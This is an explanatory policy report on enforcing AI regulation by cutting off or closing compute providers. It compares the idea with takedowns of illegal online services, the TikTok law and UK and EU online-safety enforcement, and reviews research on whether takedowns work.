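# Shutting down non-compliant digital services and compute providers to enforce AI rules

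## What is being proposed when people speak of shutting down compute providers?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. These are large buildings with heavy power supplies, cooling and fast networks. During training, a model learns from data in a long run on many chips at once. Answering one request with the finished model takes far less compute, but a popular service answers so many requests that the total becomes very large. Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations in its training run. Some laws attach duties to models whose training compute exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act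 is 10^25 FLOP.

Some of the leading AI developers own hardly any of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's fleet had a capacity of about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. A company that supplies large amounts of compute to others is a compute provider. The legal term for what most cloud providers sell is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means renting out computing hardware over a network. A company can own many chips without being a provider. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but Meta has no cloud division, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip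 Owners* explains.

Since so much AI work runs on rented machines, a government can try to regulate AI through the companies that rent them out. It can set an access policy, which governs who may use large amounts of compute and on what conditions. One common condition is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, borrowed from banking, which requires a provider to establish who a customer is before serving them. Shutting a provider down comes into question when it refuses to comply. The idea rests on little text. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) devotes three short paragraphs to cutting off compute, and one sentence in them compares this to how authorities close online services that break the law.

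### Why compute looks governable

Sastry and colleagues base their case on compute being detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and on its supply chain being concentrated. Data, algorithms and trained models do much worse on most of these criteria, mainly because anyone who has a copy can make another.

Large data centers are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 advanced chips, of the kind Amazon announced in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Buildings like that need permits and grid connections, and they show up on satellite images. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project, which uses such images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites in September 2026. That is a large share for an outside group, and a regulator with legal powers to demand information would presumably cover more. Finding a building is only a first step,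 because a satellite image does not show which models run inside or for whom.

Excludability matters most for a shutdown. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply. Nobody can do this with a published algorithm. For rented compute, the provider holds the chip, so a regulator can exclude users only if the provider complies or can be compelled to.

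Compute is quantifiable, meaning that people can count chips, look up their specifications and calculate how much computing they can do. Sastry and colleagues put the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at 990 trillion operations per second and assume that a training run achieves 30% of it. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 94 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips for 39 days. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a legal threshold in FLOP into a quantity they record.

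The amount of compute used to train a model may not show how dangerous it is. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 operations, far below any threshold for general models. Regulators also get their compute figures from the companies themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of checking these figures.

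The fourth property is that only a few companies supply the chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could supply. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip. Barnett (2026) still describes this supply chain as extremely concentrated in *The Closing Window*. Concentration helps a regulator because a provider that loses its chips, or its right to buy more, cannot easily turn to another source.

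None of the four is permanent. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. That range is very wide, but even the low end is a serious problem for fixed thresholds. Barnett also notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government that controls large providers therefore has considerable control over training, but much less over a model whose trained parameters, or weights, have already spread.

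### The passage on "digital norm enforcement"

Sastry and colleagues list four ways in which compute could help to enforce AI rules. Three depend on technical controls over the chips: limits on how many can be networked together, a way to disable them remotely, and a lock that blocks a training run unless several parties agree to it. The fourth, which they call digital norm enforcement, needs no new hardware because it uses the control that cloud companies already have over their own machines.

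1. A regulator makes access to large-scale compute conditional on some risk-reducing policy. In the paper's example, a developer that plans a large deployment must first submit the results of an audit of its model.
2. The IaaS company applies the condition. It can cap the total compute that a customer uses, which is a milder measure than refusing chips altogether.
3. If a potential violation comes to light, the company restricts the customer's access, at any time.
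4. The company does not decide who qualifies. Regulatory mandates settle that, and the company contributes only its technical ability to carry them out.

The argument for the last step is that a provider earns revenue from every customer it admits, while the harm from a badly run AI project falls largely on other people, so a provider left to decide for itself will tend to admit too many. This is plausible, and it is the usual reason for not letting sellers police their own sales. But the same profit motive also gives a provider a reason to enforce the rules laxly, by checking documents lightly or delaying before it cuts off a large account, and Sastry and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Moving the decision about access to a regulator would fix the first problem but not the lax enforcement. Some sanction against the provider therefore seems to be needed, and the passage contains none.

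The paper describes regulating access in this way as "akin to how digital services are shut down for legal violations", and gives the hosting of illegal online drug markets as an example. It refers the reader to Section 5.A for more, but that section covers the limitations of compute governance and does not mention drug markets. It warns that remote kill switches create security risks, that central control over compute invites abuse of power, and that cutting off access is "a blunt instrument".

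Sastry and colleagues develop the comparison more fully when discussing reporting duties. They imagine that an AI system has caused harm and regulators have traced it to a particular model. Regulators could then work with the compute provider to shut the system down at once and find out who deployed it. Sastry and colleagues observe that the people behind malicious websites often stay anonymous, so the best available measure is to shut down the servers, and close contact with the host helps this happen quickly.

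The two versions of the comparison give the compute provider different roles. In the discussion of reporting, the AI developer corresponds to the drug market, and the compute provider corresponds to the hosting company that helps the authorities close it. The provider is an intermediary, a company between a service and its users that can cut the service off. In the sentence about digital norm enforcement, read literally, the service that gets shut down is the one hosting the drug market, so the compute provider would be the target. The surrounding paragraph favours the first reading, since it is about relying on IaaS companies for enforcement. The comparison therefore supports, at most, using providers to cut off their customers. A takedown (action that puts an online service out of its users' reach) aimed at a provider that refuses to cooperate goes beyond this argument and needs a separate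 defence.

Sastry and colleagues seem aware that something is missing here. In an appendix of open research questions, they ask how policymakers should encourage and enforce responsible conduct by providers. They mention regulation, export controls, partial liability for customers' misuse and voluntary schemes, but not closing a provider. They also did not pursue the drug-market comparison afterwards. Two summaries of the work for wider audiences, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) and *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), both illustrate enforcement with chip networking and shared control of training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* also cautions that several of the original paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, that many of the mechanisms had received only cursory study, and that the authors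 do not necessarily endorse every statement in the paper.

The passage also allows access to be restricted over a "potential" violation without saying who must be convinced of the violation or how a customer could object, although the authors recommend judicial review and other safeguards for compute controls in general. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of the power to halt AI systems, finds the same gap in legislation, with no US federal statute settling who may stop what in AI, and on what evidence. Perez argues that talk of a kill switch makes stopping sound like an engineering problem when much of the difficulty lies in deciding those questions.

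### Four things a regulator might shut down

"Shutting down a provider" can refer to measures of very different size. A shutdown order is a binding official instruction to stop, and it can have any of four targets.

The narrowest shutdown targets one customer's workload or account. A workload is a job, such as training a model, that a customer runs on the provider's machines. Stopping it does not affect the provider's other customers. Digital norm enforcement, as Sastry and colleagues describe it, operates at this level. However, Ansari notes that a customer whom one provider turns away can split the work among several others or take it to another country.

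An order can also target an AI model or service, regardless of where it runs. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It could do this because it controlled access wherever the models ran. An order to a single compute provider might have achieved little, because Anthropic rents compute from several companies, including Amazon, Google and SpaceX.

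A data centre is a physical site, and closing it stops every workload inside. The owner and the user are often different companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user, so closing the site over a breach by SpaceXAI would stop Anthropic's work there even if Anthropic had broken no rule. Most data centres also run work unrelated to AI. Closing a data centre does not destroy a model if a copy exists elsewhere. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

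The largest target is the provider's whole business. An order of this kind would stop the company from renting out compute to any customer at any site, and would do the most harm to customers and services that broke no rule. For a small firm with one building, the effect may be much the same as closing a data centre, but for Amazon or Microsoft the effect would be far larger. It is also not always obvious which company counts as the provider. Microsoft rents some of its compute from smaller specialised clouds and then rents it to its own customers, and outside investors or the data centre's developer sometimes own part of the hardware. An order addressed to one of these firms may leave the chips running under another.

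### Two ways for a provider to break the rules

A customer's violation and a provider's violation call for different answers, and providers can go wrong in two distinct ways.

One way for a provider to fail to comply is to resist an access policy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international system to pause AI development, would require providers to identify customers who exceed a set amount of compute, log their use, report suspicious activity, deny compute above the threshold to anyone they have not verified, and open their records to inspectors. A provider could announce that it will not check anyone, or it could pretend to comply while accepting forged papers or leaving a customer connected after an order to cut them off.

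The other is to keep applying a threshold after the regulator has revised it. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year, because they can soon become too loose or too strict. Suppose a regulator requires checks on anyone who buys more than 10^26 FLOP, then lowers the figure to 10^25. On the assumptions used earlier, a customer who rents 20,000 H100 chips for 39 days uses about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the provider must now check that customer. A provider whose systems still use the old figure will accept the job without checking the customer, even if it performs every check the old rule required.

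Such a provider may be stalling, may have missed a notice, or may be halfway through a software change, and its records could look the same in each case. It also matters whether the revision raises or lowers the threshold. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold for models from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. If a regulator similarly raised a threshold for customer checks, a provider that kept the old figure would be checking more customers than the law required, which is a weak reason to close it.

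## How are unlawful online services taken offline?

An online service depends on several companies besides the one that runs it. One houses its servers, another connects them to the internet, a third keeps its web address working, and others may distribute its app or handle its payments. An authority that cannot act against the operator may still be able to act against one of these intermediaries. Sastry and colleagues draw on this practice when they compare cutting off compute to closing illegal drug markets. The practice covers very different actions, taken on very different legal grounds.

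### Where a service can be cut off

The most direct way to take a service offline is to act against its operator. A regulator can order a company to stop, a court can back the order with penalties, and police can arrest the people behind a criminal site. These measures require the authorities to know who the operator is and to have some power over them.

The hosting company, which supplies the servers, is the intermediary most like a compute provider. It can switch the servers off, and police with a warrant can seize them. European Union law normally exempts a host from liability for what its customers store if it does not know of anything illegal and acts promptly once it finds out. A host that ignores a notice about illegal content can therefore lose the exemption. Even a cooperative host cannot stop the operator from copying the site to someone else's servers.

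Hosts buy their internet connections from larger networks, called upstream providers. If a host's upstream providers disconnect it, all its customers go offline. Companies that sell internet access to the public can block their subscribers from reaching a site, but it stays online for everyone else. English courts have ordered them to block copyright-infringing sites since 2011. Users can get around such a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country.

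A domain name is the readable address that the internet's naming system translates into a server's numerical address. One organisation keeps the master list for each ending, such as .com. Verisign, an American company, keeps the .com list, so a US court can have any .com address redirected to a government notice, even if the site's owner and servers are abroad. The site can return under a different domain name.

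Apple and Google decide which apps most phones can easily install. If they remove an app from their stores, new users cannot download it there and existing users stop receiving updates, but copies already on phones keep working as long as the app's servers stay online.

Payment firms can cut off a service's income without blocking access to it. A 2006 US law requires banks and card networks to block payments to unlawful gambling sites. Officials have also pressured payment firms without such a law. In 2015 an Illinois sheriff urged Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, an advertising site that he accused of helping sex traffickers, and both did so within days. A federal appeals court then held that his threats violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

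### Seizing a criminal market

Authorities could not use several of these routes against Silk Road, the drug market that Ross Ulbricht opened in 2011. It ran on Tor, a network that hides a server's location from visitors. A Tor site has no ordinary domain name for a court to redirect. Silk Road also had no app, and it took payment in Bitcoin, so no card company could cut it off.

US investigators could still go after the server and the site's operator. They traced the server to Iceland, where police copied its contents for them in July 2013. On 1 October, FBI agents arrested Ulbricht in a San Francisco public library while he was logged in as the site's administrator on his laptop. The FBI then replaced the site with a seizure notice. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2015, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

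The US Justice Department counted more than 250,000 listings for drugs and toxic chemicals on AlphaBay, a later market of the same type, compared with about 14,000 listings of all kinds on Silk Road when it closed. Thai police arrested AlphaBay's founder, Alexandre Cazes, in Bangkok on 5 July 2017, and authorities in several countries seized its servers.

Dutch police had meanwhile taken over a rival market, Hansa, after German police arrested its two administrators in June. The Dutch police ran it secretly for about four weeks, changed its code to record passwords and delivery addresses, and waited for AlphaBay's customers to arrive. When they shut Hansa on 20 July, they gave Europol, the EU's police agency, some 10,000 buyers' addresses outside the Netherlands.

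Nobody warned the operators in any of these cases, because a warning would have given them time to move the site or destroy evidence. Investigators treated the hosting companies mainly as places to search. Prosecutors charged the people who ran the markets under ordinary criminal law, which required no new duty on hosts.

### Closing a host that shelters crime

Some hosts, known in the security industry as bulletproof hosts, advertise that they will ignore complaints and protect customers from the police. Enforcement against them targets the provider itself, a step that the drug-market comparison does not justify on its own.

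In June 2009, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, sued and shut down Pricewert, an internet service provider that traded as 3FN. The Escapist described this as the first time the agency had done so to an internet service provider. The FTC alleged that Pricewert recruited criminals as customers and hosted spyware, child sexual abuse material and control servers for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Servers it hosted allegedly controlled more than 4,500 malicious programs. When security researchers asked Pricewert to remove material, it either ignored them or moved the customer to another of its internet addresses. The FTC also had logs of senior employees discussing with criminals how to configure botnets.

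The FTC was able to take Pricewert offline without the company's cooperation. A federal judge issued a temporary order that froze Pricewert's assets and required its upstream providers and data centres to stop serving it, and they disconnected its servers. The judge acted before Pricewert could respond, and a company spokesman complained that it had heard nothing from the FTC beforehand, as BetaNews reported in *FTC shuts down bad-actor ISP* (2009). The court issued a longer-lasting preliminary injunction on 15 June, after the disconnection.

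The case ended in 2010, when the court permanently banned the illegal activities. It also appointed a receiver to sell the servers and other assets, and ordered Pricewert to hand over $1.08 million (FTC, 2010). The FTC relied on its general power to act against unfair business practices, not on a statute about hosting, and argued that Pricewert's conduct had injured consumers.

In September 2019, more than 600 German police officers raided CyberBunker, a hosting company that operated from a former military bunker in the town of Traben-Trarbach, and seized about 400 servers. The company's customers included Wall Street Market, one of the largest drug markets of its time. In 2021, a court in Trier convicted eight people of belonging to a criminal organisation and sentenced the main defendant to five years and nine months in prison.

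The same court acquitted them of assisting in roughly 249,000 crimes that customers had committed through the servers, because it could not establish that the defendants knew enough about the individual offences. Proving such knowledge is a serious difficulty in holding any host responsible for its customers' acts, even a host that built its business on not asking about them. Prosecutors avoided this problem only because German law separately punishes membership of the organisation.

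Governments can also use sanctions, which require neither a raid nor a trial. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that they accused of serving the LockBit ransomware group. In July the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, based in St Petersburg, for hosting ransomware and data-stealing software. Such sanctions freeze the company's property in the sanctioning country and forbid people and firms there to do business with it. Banks and network suppliers then have to drop the company or risk penalties.

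Sanctions do not take servers offline in a country that ignores them. Dutch police were able to take 127 of Zservers' machines offline the day after the sanctions announcement because the machines were in Amsterdam. Aeza apparently kept operating after it was sanctioned. In November 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Hypercore, a British company, as a front to which Aeza had moved some of its infrastructure.

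The authorities accused all four hosts of knowingly serving criminals. A compute provider that refuses to check its customers' identities might never have served a criminal, so a regulator would need the legal power to close it for refusing to check.

### TikTok and the liability of intermediaries

Unlike a bulletproof host, the video app TikTok was a lawful business, run in the United States by a Californian company and used by more than 170 million Americans. The government objected to its Chinese owner, ByteDance, which Chinese law requires to assist with intelligence work. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), President Trump tried in 2020 to prohibit transactions with ByteDance under emergency economic powers. Federal courts blocked the prohibitions because they exceeded those powers. Negotiations over a security agreement in 2021 and 2022 also failed.

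Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. Under the text in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the prohibition applies to anyone who, within US borders, distributes or updates TikTok through an app store or provides the hosting that makes this possible. It does not apply to TikTok itself. The prohibition would begin after 270 days, on 19 January 2025, and a sale that ended Chinese control would lift it.

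The Act defines a hosting service as one that supplies storage and computing resources for websites or online services, and it mentions cloud hosting. A definition like that would cover a cloud company that runs a chatbot for an AI developer. It would probably not cover the same company if it only trained the developer's next model, because a training run is not an online service.

A company that broke the prohibition faced a civil penalty with a simple formula:

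maximum penalty = $5,000 × number of US users who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result of the violation

The maximum penalty is $5 billion for one million users and $850 billion for all 170 million, which is more than twice Apple's worldwide sales in 2024. A court might never have imposed anything near $850 billion, but the sum was too large for any company's lawyers to treat as a cost of doing business. Congress gave users some protection. The Attorney General could not pursue them individually, and TikTok had to give them their account data on request before the prohibition began.

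TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that the Act violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court upheld it on 17 January 2025, two days before it took effect, with no justice dissenting. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It found that the government's reason for acting, to keep Americans' data from China, had nothing to do with what people said on TikTok. The Act therefore had to pass only an intermediate test, which required it to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Court thought the Act passed, partly because it was a "conditional ban" that a sale of TikTok would end.

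The ruling offers limited support for other shutdowns. The justices stressed "the inherent narrowness of our holding" and wrote that a law against any other speaker would need its own analysis. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, called the remedy dramatic but noted that the government had spent years exploring alternatives with TikTok.

TikTok stopped working for its American users late on 18 January, hours before the deadline, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. Service returned the next day, after President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement, but Apple and Google did not immediately restore the app. The Justice Department wrote to them on 30 January that it would not act against them, and both companies wrote back. On 11 February the new Attorney General, Pam Bondi, replied in *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled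 Applications Act* (2025) that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" its claims for the period. The companies restored the app two days later, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in MuckRock's *Attorney General Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166*. This sequence suggests that a promise not to enforce the law was not enough for them on its own.

The Act allowed the President one extension of at most 90 days, and only if he certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place. Trump instead ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and kept renewing the order. The White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* lists four earlier delays, to April, June, September and December 2025. The same document added a fifth, which ran to 23 January 2026 according to Caixin Global's (2026) chronology. By then the prohibition had been in effect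 for a year without anyone enforcing it.

Throughout that year, TikTok's suppliers relied on government letters for legal protection. Lawfare lists ten companies that received them, including Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, which also rent out AI compute. On 5 April 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) told Apple and Google that it was permanently giving up its claims. The same day, it told Amazon, Microsoft and the data centre owner Digital Realty that they had broken no law, but their letters did not include the paragraph giving up the claims.

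Bondi mainly argued that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the President's national security and foreign affairs duties, and that the Act should be read so as not to limit them. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, rejected this. He pointed out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that the Act was too clear to allow an unwritten exception. He also doubted that the letters would bind a future administration. If he is right, the companies took a considerable risk, because the federal government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty.

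A new joint venture took over TikTok's American business on 22 January 2026. ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026), just below the 20% at which the Act treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took 15% each. Fortune (2026) observed that, apart from the ownership, the arrangement largely followed a 2023 proposal by TikTok that had failed to satisfy politicians. The Justice Department nevertheless concluded in July that the app functioned independently of ByteDance, and in August the White House lifted a separate ban on TikTok on government devices, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026).

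The blackout is good evidence that liability on this scale can make some of the world's largest companies cut off a popular customer overnight. But only the Attorney General could enforce the Act, so nobody else could step in when the President lost interest in a shutdown.

### Notice, fine, order, block

Online safety regulators usually proceed in stages. The regulator notifies the operator of a suspected breach and considers its reply, then fines it if the breach is proved. If the operator still doesn't comply, the regulator can seek orders against the intermediaries that serve it, with blocking as the last resort. Under the TikTok law, intermediaries faced penalties from the start, without a fine on the operator first.

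The British version of this sequence is the most detailed. The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires services to reduce the risk from illegal content and to protect children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. To go further, Ofcom must go to court. The Act lets a judge issue a service restriction order against companies inside or outside the United Kingdom that provide "ancillary services" to the offender. These include payment firms, search engines and advertising networks, so the order can reduce a site's income and make it harder to find while leaving it online.

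An access restriction order applies to companies that can block access to a service, such as internet access providers and app stores. Ofcom can seek one only if a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm or would probably not be enough. Both orders have interim versions for urgent cases, and Ofcom can apply without notifying the offender if it explains why.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets stricter conditions. The national regulator must first have exhausted its other powers, and the infringement must be causing serious harm. The regulator can then require the company's management to produce an action plan. If the plan fails, the regulator can ask a court to restrict access to the service, but only if the infringement also involves a crime that threatens people's life or safety. Interested parties get at least two weeks to comment before the request goes to court.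 A restriction lasts four weeks, and the court may allow a limited number of renewals.

Few breaches would meet those conditions. The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, imposed its first fine under the Act in December 2025. It fined the social network X €120 million for breaches that put no one's life in danger, which concerned its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

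Ofcom has come closer to using its final powers. In January 2026 its officials said they could ask a court to block X over misuse of the Grok chatbot's image editing, but would first have to clear a "high bar", as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'*. In May Ofcom announced that it was preparing an application against a suicide forum, which it had already fined £950,000, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). The forum then geoblocked most British users by turning away connections that appeared to come from the UK. In July Ofcom concluded that it could take no further legal action, although people could still reach the forum through a VPN, as Bennett (2026) reported in *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*.

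The threat had some effect, since the forum withdrew from most of its British audience without a court order. Fines alone sometimes work too. A pornography company introduced age checks in 2026 as Ofcom fined it £730,000, including £30,000 for ignoring a request for information (Ofcom, 2026).

The overall record is weaker. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a parliamentary committee, reported 31 fines against 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, for a combined £135,000. Ofcom had concentrated on small, risky services, most of them abroad, and some had set up their companies specifically to avoid enforcement. Two weeks later, Ofcom's chief executive told another committee that four of the sites had geoblocked the UK and three were running unchanged, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat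 in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026).

Supporters of the Online Safety Act complain that its enforcement is ineffective. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, attributes much of the slowness of enforcement to the safeguards that come with giving a regulator such wide powers. Ofcom has to consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights law and hear each company before it decides.

Griffiths asked the committee to consider removing several obstacles. A court can currently issue an order only while a breach continues, so a site that geoblocks the UK avoids an order even though it could reopen the next day. Ofcom also cannot obtain an order merely because a company has not paid its fine. An interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. He also wanted clarification that one order can be extended to copies of a site at new addresses without returning to court. Even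 with these changes, he did not expect a court-led process to be particularly fast, and he suggested that Ofcom might be given its own power to require a service to take interim action in urgent cases.

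## Do takedowns work, and does the comparison fit compute providers?

A takedown can remove a service without reducing the activity people used it for. The operator may reopen at a new address, or users and sellers may move to a substitute, which criminologists call displacement. Researchers therefore judge a takedown by how far total activity fell and how long it took to recover. They have done this for drug sales, spam, attacks for hire and a harassment forum. All of these are criminal or abusive, so the results apply to compute providers only as far as those providers resemble the services studied.

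### Closing a drug market

In November 2014, police from 16 European countries and the United States arrested 17 people and closed several online drug markets in Operation Onymous. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, tracked five of the largest markets for 41 weeks up to the operation and 21 weeks after it. Police closed three of the five but not Agora or Evolution. The researchers estimated sales by counting feedback messages, which buyers usually leave after a purchase.

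Sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that police had left alone. They then rebounded, and by March 2015 those two markets were handling far more sales than all five had before the operation. Prices hardly changed, which suggests that drugs never became scarce. The data were too patchy for tests of statistical significance, so the nine-week figure is an interpretation of the trend, and the markets had already been growing quickly.

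Of the dealers who had sold only on the closed markets, 6% were selling on Agora or Evolution, two markets that stayed open, four weeks after the closures, and 8% after twelve weeks. Most of the dealers may have given up, but any who came back under a new name would have looked like newcomers.

A larger study, *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, counted sellers' names on 39 markets between 2013 and 2015. The count fell by 627 after Operation Onymous, a police operation across 17 countries. It fell more, by 910, after Evolution, the largest market, closed in 2015 without any police action.

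The 2017 operation against AlphaBay and Hansa was an attempt to stop sellers from moving to another market. Dutch police were secretly running Hansa when many AlphaBay users fled there. *Lost in the Dream?* (Van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) examines Dream Market, which became the largest market afterwards. New registrations on Dream Market's forum rose from about 20 a day to more than 60. The researchers looked up the 220 vendors who joined in July and August, using a search engine that matched usernames and encryption keys across markets. Half had previously sold only on AlphaBay, 8% on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and 2% only on Hansa. The other 40% had no traceable history.

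Some of that 40% may have been established sellers who dropped their old identities because they feared the police knew them. They would have lost a lot by doing this, since buyers choose sellers by reputation. *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, an earlier analysis of the same events by Van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues, compares this to a Michelin-starred restaurant changing its name, location and phone number. It also finds that no vendors registered on Dream Market on 22 and 23 July, just after the Dutch police revealed what they had done.

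However, genuine newcomers would look the same in these data as frightened sellers using new names. Hansa was also much smaller than AlphaBay, so few migrants would have come from it in any case. The results support the idea that infiltration damages trust in a way that ordinary closure does not, but they don't show that people bought fewer drugs.

The online drug trade has lasted. The Archetyp market had more than half a million active users when European police closed it in June 2025, nearly twelve years after Silk Road was shut down, according to *An archetypal drug market*, by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime.

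### Repeating the takedown

A denial-of-service attack overloads a website or a home internet connection with traffic. Illegal services sell these attacks by subscription, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers are young people who want to disconnect opponents from online games. Researchers can count these attacks more reliably than drug sales, because they can set up decoy servers that attackers try to use.

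Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), and Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, applied the same type of statistical model to weekly attack counts. The model estimates how many attacks to expect from the long-term trend and the time of year. It then assigns a coefficient, β, to the weeks after a police action or similar event, which converts into a percentage:

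change in attacks = e^β − 1

After an FBI operation in December 2018, there were 32% fewer attacks than expected (β = −0.393). The table's results up to 2018 come from Collier and colleagues, and the later ones come from Vu and colleagues.

| Action | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its section for attack services | 30% | 13 weeks |
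| April 2018: police seize Webstresser, a large seller, and arrest its alleged administrators | 21% | 3 weeks |
| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 domain names and arrests three operators | 32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022: police in several countries seize 49 domain names | 20–40% | about 6 weeks |
| May 2023: police seize 13 more domain names | no significant fall | none |

Acting against many sellers at once worked better than acting against Webstresser alone. The December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest sellers, but the third ended up with about 60% of the market as it recovered. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed services returned under a similar name.

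Repeating a takedown did not add to its effect. The December 2022 seizures hit 48 services, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five of the 48 came back, half of them within 19 hours. The May 2023 seizures hit 11 services, nine of which police had already seized in December, and all 11 returned. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first round may have driven out only the less committed operators. Those who stayed were also better prepared, and the typical time between registering a new address and having a working site fell from eight hours to two. But the second round was much smaller than the first, so it is weak evidence of what a second round on the same scale would have done.

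Sites that returned after the first round of takedowns got 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. The number of attacks still recovered within about six weeks, so customers had probably found other sellers. The two largest sites, which reported carrying out more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds.

Even the effect of the first round may be overstated. Two of Vu and colleagues' four datasets show a similar dip at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the fall in attacks as an upper bound on the seizures' effect.

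Britain's National Crime Agency tried a cheaper measure, aimed at reducing demand. Between December 2017 and June 2018, it paid for search advertisements that warned people looking for attack services that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those months, while attacks on American targets kept rising. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, but its effect faded soon after the advertisements stopped.

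### Cutting off a shared supplier

Many illegal services can depend on one supplier, which makes that supplier an attractive target. McColo, a hosting company in California, is the best-known example. Its servers controlled six large spam botnets, including Srizbi, the subject of *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009). By one estimate, the botnets controlled from McColo sent more than 75% of the world's spam.

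On 11 November 2008, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet voluntarily cut it off after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation into its customers. Spam fell immediately, but reported declines ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, said the low figures probably came from firms that counted only the messages left after their first filters. Its own count of all delivery attempts fell by about 60%.

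Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, confirmed the drop with seven weeks of data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Ordinary email stayed fairly steady, so the drop was specific to spam. Before the disconnection, the provider rejected up to 900,000 messages a day addressed to people who did not exist, and afterwards it rejected about 50,000.

Spam began to rise again after two weeks but took four months to regain its old level, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). The effect lasted longer than that of any of the drug market or attack service takedowns above. It was still temporary, because disconnecting McColo left the hijacked computers infected and spammers only needed new servers to control them.

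The HackForums result fits this pattern. The forum did not close any seller, but it was where sellers found customers, and the longest decline in the table followed its loss. Arrests may also have contributed to the decline, because police had arrested several people behind attack services in the weeks before.

Webstresser was also a shared supplier. Collier and colleagues believe that smaller services had been reselling its attacks and stopped working when it was shut down, yet the overall effect lasted only three weeks. Such resale appears to be highly concentrated. After the 2022 and 2023 seizures, Vu and colleagues recorded the automated requests that customers' and resellers' systems kept sending to the seized sites, and ten suppliers accounted for 97% of those requests. This concentration helps the police only if customers cannot quickly replace a supplier, and Webstresser's customers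 apparently managed to do so.

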